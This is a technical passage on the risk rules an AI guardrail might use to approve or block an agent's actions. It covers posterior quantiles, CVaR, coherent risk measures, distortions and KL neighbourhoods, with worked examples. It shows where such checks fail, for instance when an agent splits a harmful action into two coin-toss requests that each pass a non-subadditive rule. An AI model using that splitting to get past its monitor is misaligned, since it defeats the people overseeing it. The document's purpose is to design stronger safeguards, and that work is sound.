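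Raising the bound on a fixed timetable can also give the next patient a higher dose than the one that has just caused a severe toxicity. The toxicity moves the posterior towards lower tolerated doses, but the higher bound selects a point further up the posterior, and the second effect can be larger. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, prevent this by raising the bound only after a patient has had no dose-limiting toxicity. They simulated 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten relationships between dose and toxicity. In most of these, their version identified the maximum tolerated dose better than a fixed bound of 0.25 did, and it performed about as well as the other rising bounds. An AI guardrail whose β rose with time alone could likewise become more permissive just after an accident.

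Like any rule based on a quantile, the trials' rule ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. Suppose a dose has an 80 per cent probability of a toxicity rate of 0.20 and a 20 per cent probability of a rate of 0.95. Its average rate is 0.35, so a rule that capped the average at one third would reject it. Overdose control with a bound of 0.25 would allow it, because the probability that the rate exceeds one third is only 0.20. In practice the investigators increase doses gradually and see most side effects within weeks, so they can correct a mistake after a few patients. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) adds some information about severity by recording moderate side effects as well, which makes the next increase smaller.

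No choice of β helps when all the curves omit something important. Tighiouart and Rogatko's 2010 review discusses a trial of naptumonab estafenatox and shows that leaving an important predictor of toxicity out of the dose assignments led to severe side effects in a high percentage of patients. A significant proportion also received suboptimal doses.

### The seismic hazard dispute

Seismologists have argued about quantiles and averages in much the same way that designers of a guardrail might. A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis produces a hazard curve, which estimates how often per year the shaking at a site will exceed each level of ground motion. Experts disagree about the models behind the estimate, so they draw a logic tree in which each fork is an open question and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. Each complete path through the tree is a hypothesis with its own hazard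 curve. Engineers designing a nuclear power plant then have to decide how to use the many curves that result.

In 2005 the journal *Earthquake Spectra* published both sides of the argument over whether to summarize seismic hazard by its mean or its fractiles. Abrahamson and Bommer described the hazard by its fractiles. McGuire, Cornell and Toro replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that the mean is always preferable when a decision requires a single representation of the hazard. They argued that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents set by safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson (2005), in *Against fractiles*, also favored the mean. On this view, the branch weights are probabilities, the law of total probability combines them into the mean, and using a fractile discards that information.

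Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, give what they think is the unspoken reason for using fractiles. Suppose there are five biased coins whose probabilities of heads are 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, with weights that make the average 0.54. If someone picks a new coin at random for every toss, 54 per cent of tosses will be heads in the long run. But a hazard analysis is like tossing the same unknown coin every year, so the long-run frequency will be 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, not 0.54. Fractiles describe where the true frequency may lie. Marzocchi and colleagues add that testing only the mean can lead scientists to reject a reliable set of models. If the coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, enough tosses will refute 0.54 even though the set included the correct value.

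The example refutes the claim that the mean is the true hazard. It is less effective against McGuire, Cornell and Toro's point about decisions, since someone betting on a single toss should use 0.54 in both cases. Marzocchi and colleagues prefer to report the whole distribution, and consider the mean no more legitimate as a summary than the median or the mode. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, defends the weights as probabilities. Musson argues that the formal objection to this applies only for people who think a branch means that its model is true.

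The mean is sensitive to opinions about extremes. Around 1990, two organisations analysed the hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, and Cornell compared their results in 1992. The median curves for a given site were broadly similar, but one organisation's fractiles were much more widely spread, which made its mean hazard significantly higher. Supporters of the mean can argue that more uncertainty about a dangerous event ought to raise the estimate, while supporters of fractiles can object that the higher estimate came from the least well-founded part of the analysis.

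A weakness of quantiles is that they depend on where analysts draw the line between randomness and uncertainty about the model, which is partly a matter of choice. Analysts who know little about the faults near a site can use one simple model in which earthquakes strike at random, or they can list many possible arrangements of faults and give each its own branch. The mean may be about the same either way, but the quantiles will spread out only if there are many branches. In the running example, a designer could replace the five hypotheses with a single model that gives harm a probability of 0.033. The average would not change, but every quantile would become 0.033.

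The choice of scale affects averages but not quantiles. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Bommer and Scherbaum, 2008) suggests that it may be more rational to average the ground motions that the branches predict for a fixed return period than to average the frequencies first and read off the ground motion. The two procedures generally give different averages but the same quantiles, because a quantile depends only on the order of the predictions. Averaging the log-odds of harm over the five hypotheses and converting back to a probability gives 0.0038, while averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.033. The quantile at β = 0.10 is 0.05 on both scales. A defender of averaging would answer that a guardrail should average probabilities, because the law of total probability applies to them and not to their log-odds.

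Engineers still use both the mean and upper quantiles to set design levels. Engineering guidance often recommends the mean, but *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) gives the mean and the 84th fractile as examples of what designers of critical infrastructure use. The paper compares thirty site studies that report a mean together with fractiles, nearly all for nuclear facilities. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published updated guidelines in 2018 on how analysts should capture the uncertainty in their inputs, which matters whichever summary engineers then choose.

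The 84th fractile is the quantile at β = 0.16. Whether it is more cautious than the mean depends on how widely the models' predictions differ. If the predictions follow a lognormal distribution whose logarithms have standard deviation σ, the 84th fractile is about e^σ times the median and the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. The fractile is higher until σ reaches about 2, where both are roughly seven times the median, and the mean is higher for larger σ. The predictions for the action in the table do not follow a lognormal distribution, and their 84th fractile is 0.01, again below the average of 0.033.

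## Conditional value at risk over the posterior

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm prediction within the most alarming share β of the posterior, where the designer again chooses the tail mass β. In the running example with β = 0.05, CVaR depends on whether the two most alarming hypotheses predict a small chance of harm or certain harm, while the quantile does not.

The calculation starts with the highest prediction and works down until the weights add up to β. The last hypothesis usually has more weight than is needed, so only the part that fits counts. The conditional value at risk is the sum of these predictions, each multiplied by its counted weight, divided by β.

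| Hypothesis | Harm prediction (h) | Weight counted, β = 0.10 | Product | Weight counted, β = 0.02 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.0160 | 0.01 | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.10 | 0.0275 | 0.02 | 0.0130 |
| Total divided by β | | | **0.275** | | **0.65** |

The most alarming hypotheses are those that predict the highest probability of harm, whatever their weights. In the example they are also the least probable, so the two are easy to confuse. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply CVaR to an agent's beliefs about its environment. They describe this as maximising performance for the least likely models, but their formula selects the models with the lowest expected reward. If hypothesis A, with weight 0.60, predicted harm with probability 0.95, it alone would determine the CVaR at β = 0.10.

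### Splitting the hypothesis at the boundary

At β = 0.10 the designer asks for an average over 10 per cent of the posterior, and only half of C's weight fits into that share, so only that half is counted. Counting all of C would give an average of 0.20 over 15 per cent of the posterior, and leaving C out would give 0.50 over 5 per cent.

Both shortcuts also make the estimate jump. When β drops just below 0.05, the version that counts the whole boundary hypothesis rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and the version that omits it rises from 0.50 to 0.90. CVaR barely changes, from 0.50 at β = 0.05 to 0.502 at β = 0.049.

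Financial mathematicians have used all three versions, sometimes under the same name. According to *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures* (Rockafellar and Royset, 2015), "tail-VaR" includes the whole boundary value, "mean shortfall" omits it, and "expected shortfall" is ambiguous in the literature. The versions agree when losses vary continuously. Otherwise, some can fail the conditions for a coherent risk measure, as *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) points out. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) shows that, of the three, only the version that splits the boundary value is coherent. With a finite list of hypotheses, the boundary nearly always falls inside one of them, so a guardrail would constantly face this problem.

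A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev does the splitting automatically:

CVaR(β) = the minimum over t of { t + (1/β) × [w₁ max(h₁ − t, 0) + w₂ max(h₂ − t, 0) + …] }

The expression in square brackets is the average amount by which the predictions exceed t, with predictions below t counting as zero. With β = 0.10 and t = 0.05, D exceeds t by 0.35 and E by 0.85, so the expression equals 0.04 × 0.35 + 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0225. Dividing by 0.10 and adding t gives 0.275. Other values of t give higher results, such as 0.295 at t = 0.01 and 0.45 at t = 0.40.

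Raising t by a tiny amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(h > t)/β times as much. The total therefore falls while more than β of the posterior weight lies above t, and rises once less than β does. This puts the minimum at the posterior quantile, which here is C's prediction. Since C's prediction then equals t, C adds nothing to the second term, and we don't have to work out how much of C's weight to count.

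Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved the formula for continuous distributions in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999), and their 2002 paper extended it to discrete ones. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) uses the corresponding formula for rewards because its posterior is a finite list of hypotheses about what a human demonstrator wants. The paper notes that the expression is linear in t between neighbouring predictions, so it is enough to try each hypothesis's prediction as t.

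At β = 0.05, the quantile is 0.05 or 0.40, depending on whether the designer starts from costs or rewards. Every t from 0.05 to 0.40 minimizes the formula, so CVaR is 0.50 under either convention.

### The worst average after limited reweighting

CVaR at β is also the highest average harm that a critic could reach by changing the posterior weights. The new weights must still sum to one, and none may be more than 1/β times its original value. Rockafellar and Royset express this limit in terms of the confidence level 1 − β.

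With β = 0.10, the critic can multiply each weight by up to ten. E's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.10 and D's from 0.04 to 0.40. The remaining 0.50 goes to C, and A and B get nothing. The new average is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.275, as before. With β = 0.02, the limit is fifty, so E and D can each get half the weight, and the average is 0.65. Both interpretations must agree because the new weights are the weights counted in the table, divided by β.

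This gives CVaR a use in disputes about the prior. If E's prior odds were ten times higher, its posterior weight would be about nine times higher, and the average would be 0.105. A critic who holds that view is within the limit for β = 0.10, so the critic's average cannot exceed the CVaR of 0.275. The same is true of anyone whose posterior weights are at most ten times those of the designers. (Other limits on reweighting lead to other coherent risk measures.)

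CVaR over the posterior protects only against errors in the posterior weights. It can multiply a hypothesis's weight, but it cannot give weight to a hypothesis that has none or correct an error that all the hypotheses share. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a Bayesian estimate can be fragile. Sensitivity to changes in the posterior disappears as data remove the uncertainty about a model's parameters, but sensitivity to errors in the probabilities that the model assigns to outcomes does not. If nearly all the weight settles on one hypothesis, the estimate at any moderate β will be close to that hypothesis's prediction, even if the hypothesis is wrong.

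### CVaR compared with the other rules

CVaR is never below the posterior average, because it leaves out only the lowest predictions. It is never below the quantile with the same tail mass either, since every prediction it counts is at least as high as the quantile. And no average can exceed the highest prediction on the list. In the running example, where the posterior average is 0.033 and the maximum over all hypotheses is 0.90, the rules compare as follows:

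| β for the quantile and CVaR, α for the plausible set | Posterior quantile | CVaR | Plausible-set maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

CVaR can be higher than the plausible-set maximum, even though it is an average. At α = 0.10, the plausible set contains only A, B and C, and the maximum is C's 0.05. CVaR at β = 0.10 also includes D and E, which contribute 0.25 of its 0.275. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore block the action under CVaR but allow it under the plausible-set maximum. If α and β differ, the maximum can be higher than CVaR. At α = 0.02, the maximum is 0.40, compared with 0.275 for CVaR at β = 0.10.

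Unlike the quantile, CVaR differs between moderate and extreme warnings. In the example, CVaR at β = 0.05 is 0.50. It would be 1 if D and E both predicted certain harm, and 0.06 if they both predicted 0.06. Rockafellar and Uryasev criticise value at risk for not reflecting such differences, and consider it biased towards optimism.

A designer could get the same protection by keeping the average and lowering the threshold, but the guardrail would also block actions that CVaR allows. CVaR is never more than the average divided by β, because the predictions it counts cannot contribute more than the whole average. A guardrail that blocks whenever the average exceeds 0.02 will therefore block everything that CVaR at β = 0.10 blocks with a threshold of 0.2. But it will also block an action for which every hypothesis predicts 0.033, even though CVaR for that action is only 0.033. Lowering the threshold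 makes the guardrail stricter with every action, while switching to CVaR makes it stricter only when the hypotheses disagree. Someone who accepts the expected-loss argument will see no reason to treat two actions with the same average differently. A designer who worries that the posterior weights are wrong does have a reason, because changing the weights doesn't change the average when all the predictions are the same.

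The drawback is that CVaR depends on the most extreme predictions being accurate. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn from experience with both measures in finance that CVaR may perform relatively poorly on new data if the model gets the extremes wrong. Value at risk ignores the part of the distribution that is poorly estimated, and its own estimates are statistically more stable. Suppose that E, which has one per cent of the weight, should have predicted 0.10 instead of 0.90. CVaR at β = 0.10 would then be 0.195 instead of 0.275, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would approve the action instead of rejecting it. The quantile would still be 0.05.

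### Bayesian risk optimization

Applying CVaR to a posterior over models is an idea that comes largely from operations research, where the usual problem is to choose a decision with a low expected cost. For instance, a shop may have to decide how much stock to order without knowing the probability distribution of demand. It could estimate the distribution from past sales and treat the estimate as correct, but the resulting decision may do badly under the true distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation instead constructs a set of distributions that contains the true one with high probability, and minimises the cost under the worst member of the set. If the set is badly constructed, the decision can perform poorly in situations far more realistic than the worst case.

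Zhou and Xie introduced Bayesian risk optimization at a conference in 2015, and Wu and colleagues proposed it as a compromise between ignoring this uncertainty and considering only the worst case. The method applies a risk measure to the posterior distribution of each decision's expected cost and chooses the decision with the lowest result. Wu and colleagues study the mean, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, value at risk and CVaR. When data are plentiful, the last three approximately equal the posterior average plus a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

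A harm prediction is also an expected loss, if harm counts as a loss of 1 and its absence as 0, so the method applies directly to a guardrail's hypotheses. However, a guardrail checks a proposed action's CVaR against a limit rather than searching for the decision with the lowest CVaR. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) similarly uses posterior CVaR to limit how far a decision may violate its requirements.

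Other researchers have extended the approach to agents that learn as they act. In *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022) update the posterior after each stage of a decision problem and reapply the risk measure. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores each available action by the CVaR of its expected reward under the current posterior. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) puts such methods in a common framework, with an inner risk measure for the randomness that remains when the model is known and an outer one for uncertainty about the model. Several older approaches are special cases in which one of the two measures is an expectation or a worst case.

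### Choosing the tail mass

Wu and colleagues leave the choice of risk level open as a practical question. In 1999, Rockafellar and Uryasev described 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as common confidence levels, which correspond to tail masses of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. (They use β for the confidence level, so their β = 0.95 is β = 0.05 here.) These levels are conventions from finance, which doesn't make them right for a guardrail.

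The reweighting limit is a better starting point. If the designers think their posterior weight for a dangerous hypothesis could be too low by a factor of 25, they can set β to 1/25, or 0.04. The estimate will then be at least as high as the average under any correction of that size.

Another way to choose β starts from the threshold. Suppose that one hypothesis with weight w predicts certain harm and all the others predict none. The average is w, while CVaR is w/β, up to a maximum of 1. A guardrail with threshold c therefore blocks the action if w is greater than β × c. With c = 0.2 and β = 0.05, a hypothesis needs a weight of just over 0.01 to block an action on its own, compared with just over 0.2 under the average. If designers can say how much weight a lone hypothesis predicting certain harm should need to block an action, they can divide that weight by c to get β. The two methods may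 well give different values of β, and the designers would then have to change the threshold too or decide which consideration matters more.

If β is too small, the estimate can mostly measure ignorance. Wu and colleagues note that with value at risk at β = 0.01 and about 20 observations, the margin for uncertainty may outweigh the average cost. In an option-pricing experiment by Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, the agent trained with CVaR was overly cautious. Javed and colleagues soften the rule by mixing CVaR with the average in proportions the designer chooses. An equal mixture at β = 0.10 gives 0.154 for the running example, which is low enough to pass a threshold of 0.2.

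At β = 1, the share is the whole posterior, so CVaR is the posterior average. In papers that use confidence levels, such as *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026), this limit corresponds to a level of 0. As β approaches 0, CVaR approaches the maximum harm over all hypotheses with nonzero weight. If the list of hypotheses is finite, CVaR reaches that maximum before β reaches 0. In the example, E fills the whole share once β falls to 0.01, so reducing β further doesn't change CVaR.

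Bengio and colleagues avoided this maximum by using the plausible set, which leaves out very improbable hypotheses. CVaR has no such cut-off, but it limits the contribution of a hypothesis with weight w to at most w/β. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can add no more than 0.00001 to the estimate at β = 0.10, but at β = 0.000001 it could raise the estimate to 1 by itself.

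## Coherent risk measures

The posterior quantile and CVaR start from the same posterior and tail mass, but only CVaR meets the standard that financial mathematicians usually apply to measures of risk. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set that standard in *Coherent Measures of Risk* by proposing four properties that a measure of risk should have and calling any measure with all four coherent. They used these properties to examine the rules of exchanges and regulators as well as methods based on quantiles.

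### The four axioms

Let R(h) be the estimate that a rule gives when the hypotheses make the harm predictions h. For harm predictions instead of financial losses, the axioms are:

1. Monotonicity: if every hypothesis predicts at least as much harm from one action as from another, the first action's estimate is at least as high.
2. Translation invariance: R(h + c) = R(h) + c for any constant c.
3. Positive homogeneity: R(λh) = λR(h) for any λ ≥ 0.
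4. Subadditivity: R(h + h′) ≤ R(h) + R(h′).

One of the rules that Wu and colleagues studied, the average plus a multiple of the variance, violates monotonicity. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and one predicts certain harm while the other predicts none. If the variance is multiplied by 4, the estimate is 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5. If both hypotheses predict certain harm, the variance is zero and the estimate falls to 1.

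Translation invariance requires that adding 0.01 to every hypothesis's predicted probability of harm also adds 0.01 to the estimate. Homogeneity makes the estimate zero when every prediction is zero, so the two axioms together imply that when all the hypotheses predict the same probability, the estimate equals that probability. The bound that Bengio and colleagues derived from the largest product w × h does not have this property. With the same δ and prior weight as before, it gives about 2 for an action to which every hypothesis assigns a 0.033 probability of harm.

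Homogeneity has a natural meaning when λ is between 0 and 1. If the agent tosses a fair coin and acts only on heads, every prediction halves, and the estimate should halve too.

Subadditivity applies when an action could cause two harms. Under any single hypothesis, the probability of at least one harm is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With a coherent rule, the estimate for at least one harm likewise never exceeds the sum of the separate estimates.

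The average, the quantile, CVaR and the worst case all satisfy the first two axioms (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*), so these axioms do little to distinguish between the main candidates.

### A harm split in two

Suppose an AI agent asks to run a script that might leak medical records or bank records. One hypothesis, with weight 0.04, gives the medical leak a probability of 0.9. A different hypothesis, also with weight 0.04, gives the bank leak a probability of 0.9. All other predictions are zero. With β = 0.05, the estimates are:

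| Rule | Medical leak | Bank leak | Either leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| Posterior quantile | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| CVaR | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Hypotheses that predict a medical leak hold only 0.04 of the posterior weight, as do those that predict a bank leak. This is less than β, so the quantile for each leak is zero. Hypotheses that predict a leak of either kind hold 0.08, which is more than β, so the quantile for any leak is 0.90. A guardrail that used the quantile would therefore approve the script if it checked for each kind of leak separately, but block it if it checked for any leak. For each kind, CVaR averages the 0.04 with another 0.01 of weight on hypotheses that predict no leak of that kind, which gives 0.036/0.05 = 0.72. At a threshold of 0.2, a guardrail that used CVaR would block the script whether it checked for the leaks separately or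 together.

Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, generalize this example. The quantile fails whenever two events each have probability at most β but the probability that at least one occurs is above β. They also note that this cannot happen if the losses are jointly normal and β is at most one half. A designer whose posterior is close to normal might therefore use quantiles for years without noticing the problem, which appears when several improbable hypotheses each predict a different harm.

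Even with a subadditive measure, separate checks can approve a script that a combined check would block. If the two hypotheses predicted 0.24 instead of 0.9, CVaR would be 0.19 for each leak and 0.24 for at least one leak, so at a threshold of 0.2 only the combined check would block the script. One remedy is to divide the threshold among the checks. By subadditivity, if a coherent estimate is at most 0.1 for each of two harms, it is at most 0.2 for the pair. Dividing the threshold does not help with the quantile, which can be zero for each harm even when it is above the threshold for the pair.

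### The worst average over a set of posteriors

CVaR is the highest average harm that a critic can reach by changing the posterior weights within a limit. Every coherent rule has the same form with some other limit:

R(h) = the maximum of q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … over all q in Q

Each q in the set Q assigns the hypotheses non-negative weights that add up to one. Q may depend on the posterior but not on the action. Mathematicians call this the dual representation. Artzner and colleagues describe it as the universality of scenario-based methods, and Föllmer and Weber compare the alternative probabilities to stress tests.

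Any rule of this form is coherent. Each weighted average satisfies all four axioms, and taking the maximum preserves the first three. The fourth also holds, because the critic must choose one q for the two harms combined but can choose a different q for each harm on its own, so the combined estimate cannot exceed the sum of the separate estimates.

For the converse, subadditivity and homogeneity make R a convex function of the predictions. At any point, a flat surface can therefore touch the graph of R from below without rising above it anywhere, and the slopes of this surface are the weights q. Homogeneity makes the surface pass through zero, so R equals the weighted sum of the predictions where the two touch and is at least as high everywhere else. Monotonicity rules out negative slopes, and translation invariance makes the slopes add up to one. Q consists of the slopes of all such surfaces.

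The posterior average corresponds to the smallest possible set, which contains only the posterior, and the overall maximum corresponds to the largest, in which the critic can move all the weight to any hypothesis that has some. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein, 2022) studies risk measures that, like this maximum, do not change when the probabilities change, as long as the same events remain possible. The approach aims to cover all possible scenarios without necessarily considering how probable they are. For the five hypotheses in the running example, the maximum is 0.90 under any prior that rules none of them out. Using the maximum would settle arguments about the size of the prior weights, but the strangest hypothesis could then determine the estimate.

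Many sets lie between these extremes. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) describes ε-contamination, which replaces a share ε of a prior with another distribution, usually from a restricted class. If a designer applies this to the posterior and allows any replacement, the worst average is (1 − ε) times the posterior average plus ε times the maximum. With ε = 0.05, that gives 0.076 for the action in the table.

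The plausible-set maximum is also coherent. Its Q contains every way of distributing the weight among the members of the plausible set, and these members do not depend on which action the guardrail is checking. Unlike CVaR, it is not law-invariant. A law-invariant rule depends only on the total posterior weight on each level of predicted harm, whereas membership of the plausible set depends on the weights of individual hypotheses.

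A coherent rule need not be cautious. At α = 1, the plausible set contains only A, so the estimate is 0.001, about a thirtieth of the posterior average, yet the rule satisfies all four axioms.

### Distortion functions

Instead of choosing a set of reweightings, a designer can choose a curve. A distortion function g turns one probability into another, usually larger one. It never decreases, and it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The posterior average is the area under the graph of P(h > t), the posterior probability that the harm prediction exceeds t, as t goes from 0 to 1. Applying g to this probability first gives a different estimate:

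R(h) = the area under g(P(h > t)) from t = 0 to t = 1

To calculate the estimate by hand, we rank the hypotheses from the highest harm prediction to the lowest and keep a running total of their weights. In the example, the totals are 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 1. The new weight of each hypothesis is g of the total including it, minus g of the total before it. The estimate is the average harm prediction under the new weights.

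| Rule | g(w) | Estimate for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | w | 0.033 |
| Posterior quantile, β = 0.10 | 0 up to β, then 1 | 0.05 |
| Wang transform, η = 1 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(w) + η) | 0.16 |
| Expected maximum of 10 samples | 1 − (1 − w)¹⁰ | 0.23 |
| CVaR, β = 0.10 | w/β up to β, then 1 | 0.275 |
| Overall maximum | 1 for any w above 0 | 0.90 |

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that the condition for coherence is that g is concave, meaning its slope never increases. With a concave g, posterior weight counts for more when it is higher in the ranking. Any other order of the hypotheses would give an average that is lower or the same, so the estimate is the worst average over all possible orders, which is a dual representation.

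The quantile's g is not concave, because it is flat up to β and then jumps. All the new weight goes to the hypothesis whose share of the ranking contains the jump. In the script example, the hypothesis that predicts a medical leak comes first and covers the range from 0 to 0.04, so it gets no weight, because the jump is at 0.05. If a harmless hypothesis with weight 0.02 came first instead, the leak hypothesis would cover 0.02 to 0.06 and get all the weight. Ranking hypotheses from most to least harmful therefore doesn't always give the highest estimate, so the proof of subadditivity fails.

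The Wang transform in the table uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability to a position on the bell curve, shifts that position by η and converts it back. With η = 1, it multiplies E's weight by about 9, and it would multiply a weight of one in a million at the top of the ranking by about 87. CVaR at β = 0.10 multiplies weights by at most ten but gives A and B no weight, whereas the Wang transform gives every hypothesis some weight.

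Föllmer and Weber explain that mixtures of CVaRs with different tail masses also correspond to concave distortions. Javed and colleagues' mixture of CVaR with the average is one such mixture, since the average is CVaR at β = 1.

Queeney and Benosman apply concave distortions to a distribution over models of an agent's environment. They prove that this is equivalent to optimising against the worst distribution in a set, but the agent does not have to search for that distribution during training. In their simulated control tasks, the agents performed well and safely across altered test environments.

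### The worst of K samples

With a large model, a designer may be unable to list every hypothesis and its weight. One alternative is to draw K hypotheses at random from the posterior, perhaps as an ensemble of neural networks, and take the highest harm prediction among them. This is a worst case over the ensemble, but on average it is an intermediate rule over the posterior. The maximum exceeds t unless all K predictions are t or less. If the draws are independent, its probability of exceeding t is

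1 − (1 − P(h > t))ᴷ

The expected maximum is the area under this curve, so it is the coherent rule with g(w) = 1 − (1 − w)ᴷ. For the running example it is 0.14 with 5 samples, 0.23 with 10, 0.36 with 20 and 0.71 with 100, although 100 samples still do not include E more than a third of the time.

The expected maximum of K samples is between 63 and 100 per cent of CVaR at β = 1/K. It never exceeds that CVaR because its distortion function, 1 − (1 − w)ᴷ, is never greater than CVaR's, which is the smaller of Kw and 1. It is at least 63 per cent of that CVaR because the ratio of the two functions is smallest at w = 1/K, where it is just above 1 − 1/e. Increasing the size of an ensemble therefore makes the maximum a more cautious rule, whereas it only makes the estimate of the average more accurate.

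These figures are averages over many ensembles, and a single ensemble may give a very different value. With 20 samples, the maximum is 0.90 about 18 per cent of the time, 0.40 about 46 per cent of the time, and 0.05 or less otherwise. At a threshold of 0.2, whether the guardrail approves the action depends on which samples it draws.

*New Measures for Performance Evaluation* (Cherny and Madan, 2009) uses a similar idea to rate cash flows by their expected value under stressed sampling. One form of stress takes the worst of several independent draws, and a cash flow is rated higher if the expected value of that worst draw stays positive with more draws. A designer could likewise report the largest number of samples for which an action's expected maximum stays below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, that number is eight for the action in the table.

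### Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods

Another way to define Q is to include every reweighting within a certain distance of the posterior. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler distance:

KL(q) = q₁ ln(q₁/w₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/w₂) + …

The distance is zero if q equals the posterior, and it grows as the two diverge. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) at β is the worst average over all reweightings whose distance from the posterior is at most ln(1/β).

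This limit makes EVaR at least as high as CVaR at the same β. CVaR never multiplies a weight by more than 1/β, so each logarithm is at most ln(1/β), and so is their average. Every reweighting that CVaR allows is therefore within the limit, but EVaR also allows others. For the running example at β = 0.10, EVaR gives 0.60 and CVaR gives 0.275. EVaR raises E's weight from 0.01 to 0.61, which is possible because the limit applies to the average of the logarithms, not to each one. EVaR would need a β of about 0.52 to give 0.275, so designers should not reuse a tail mass chosen for one rule in the other.

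Watson and Holmes study these neighbourhoods as a way to test how much a decision depends on probabilities that nobody can specify exactly. They prove that the worst reweighting within a given distance multiplies each weight by eᵏʰ, with a larger k for a greater distance, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. They also show that, within a broad class of distances, only this one guarantees the same result whether the data arrive all at once or in batches.

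The analyst still has to choose the distance. For small k, the worst average exceeds the posterior average by about k times the variance of the predictions, which Watson and Holmes recommend as a quick check of sensitivity. They also suggest checking whether a few samples with high losses have nearly all the weight. At β = 0.10, E alone has 61 per cent of the weight, which is at least a reason to consider a smaller distance.

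They also suggest increasing the distance until a different action could become the better choice. For a guardrail, this means finding the smallest distance at which the worst average reaches the threshold. In the running example, the posterior average is well below the threshold of 0.2, but a reweighting at a distance of 0.38 is enough to raise the average to 0.2.

The entropic risk measure, the exponential formula used by Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, penalizes the distance instead of limiting it. It is the maximum, over all reweightings q, of the average harm under q minus KL(q)/k. Föllmer and Weber call measures with this kind of penalty convex. Coherent measures are the special case in which the penalty is zero for every q in Q and infinite for every other q.

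The entropic risk measure is not coherent, because it violates homogeneity. At k = 10 it gives 0.44 for the action in the table, but 0.078 if all the predictions are halved. It also violates subadditivity. Suppose the agent submits two requests, one to carry out the action if a coin lands heads and the other to do so if the same coin lands tails. Each request has an estimate of 0.078, so both would pass even if the designer split a threshold of 0.2 between them. Together they guarantee that the agent carries out the action, which has an estimate of 0.44.

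### Axioms for money and for probabilities

In finance, Föllmer and Weber define R as the capital that someone must add to a position to make it acceptable, so each pound added reduces the requirement by a pound. Nobody can make an AI agent's action acceptable by adding capital to it, so the axioms need a separate justification for harm predictions. Monotonicity and agreement with a unanimous prediction are hard to dispute in either setting.

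Homogeneity is more controversial in finance. Föllmer and Weber question it because it makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable, however large. This objection matters little for a guardrail because harm predictions cannot exceed 1, and doubling an action's predictions also doubles its estimate, which may put the estimate over the threshold.

Watson and Holmes doubt that subadditivity is appropriate for Bayesian decisions in general. In their example, one gamble loses £10 if a fair coin lands heads and another loses £10 if the same coin lands tails, so taking both guarantees a loss of £10. Someone who can tolerate a risk of losing but not a certain loss would accept either gamble alone but refuse the pair. This does not violate the axiom, since the expected loss is £5 for each gamble and £10 for both. The example does refute the stronger claim that combining risks always makes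 them safer. The agent's two coin-toss requests have the same structure, and they show the danger of basing a guardrail on a rule that is not subadditive.

Subadditivity would be harder to defend if R measured the total loss to society, because ten accidents may be more than ten times as bad as one. The estimate for all ten should then exceed the sum of the separate estimates. For the probability of harm, though, the chance of at least one harm is no more than the sum of the separate chances under every hypothesis. Estimates that break this limit cannot all equal the true hypothesis's predictions.

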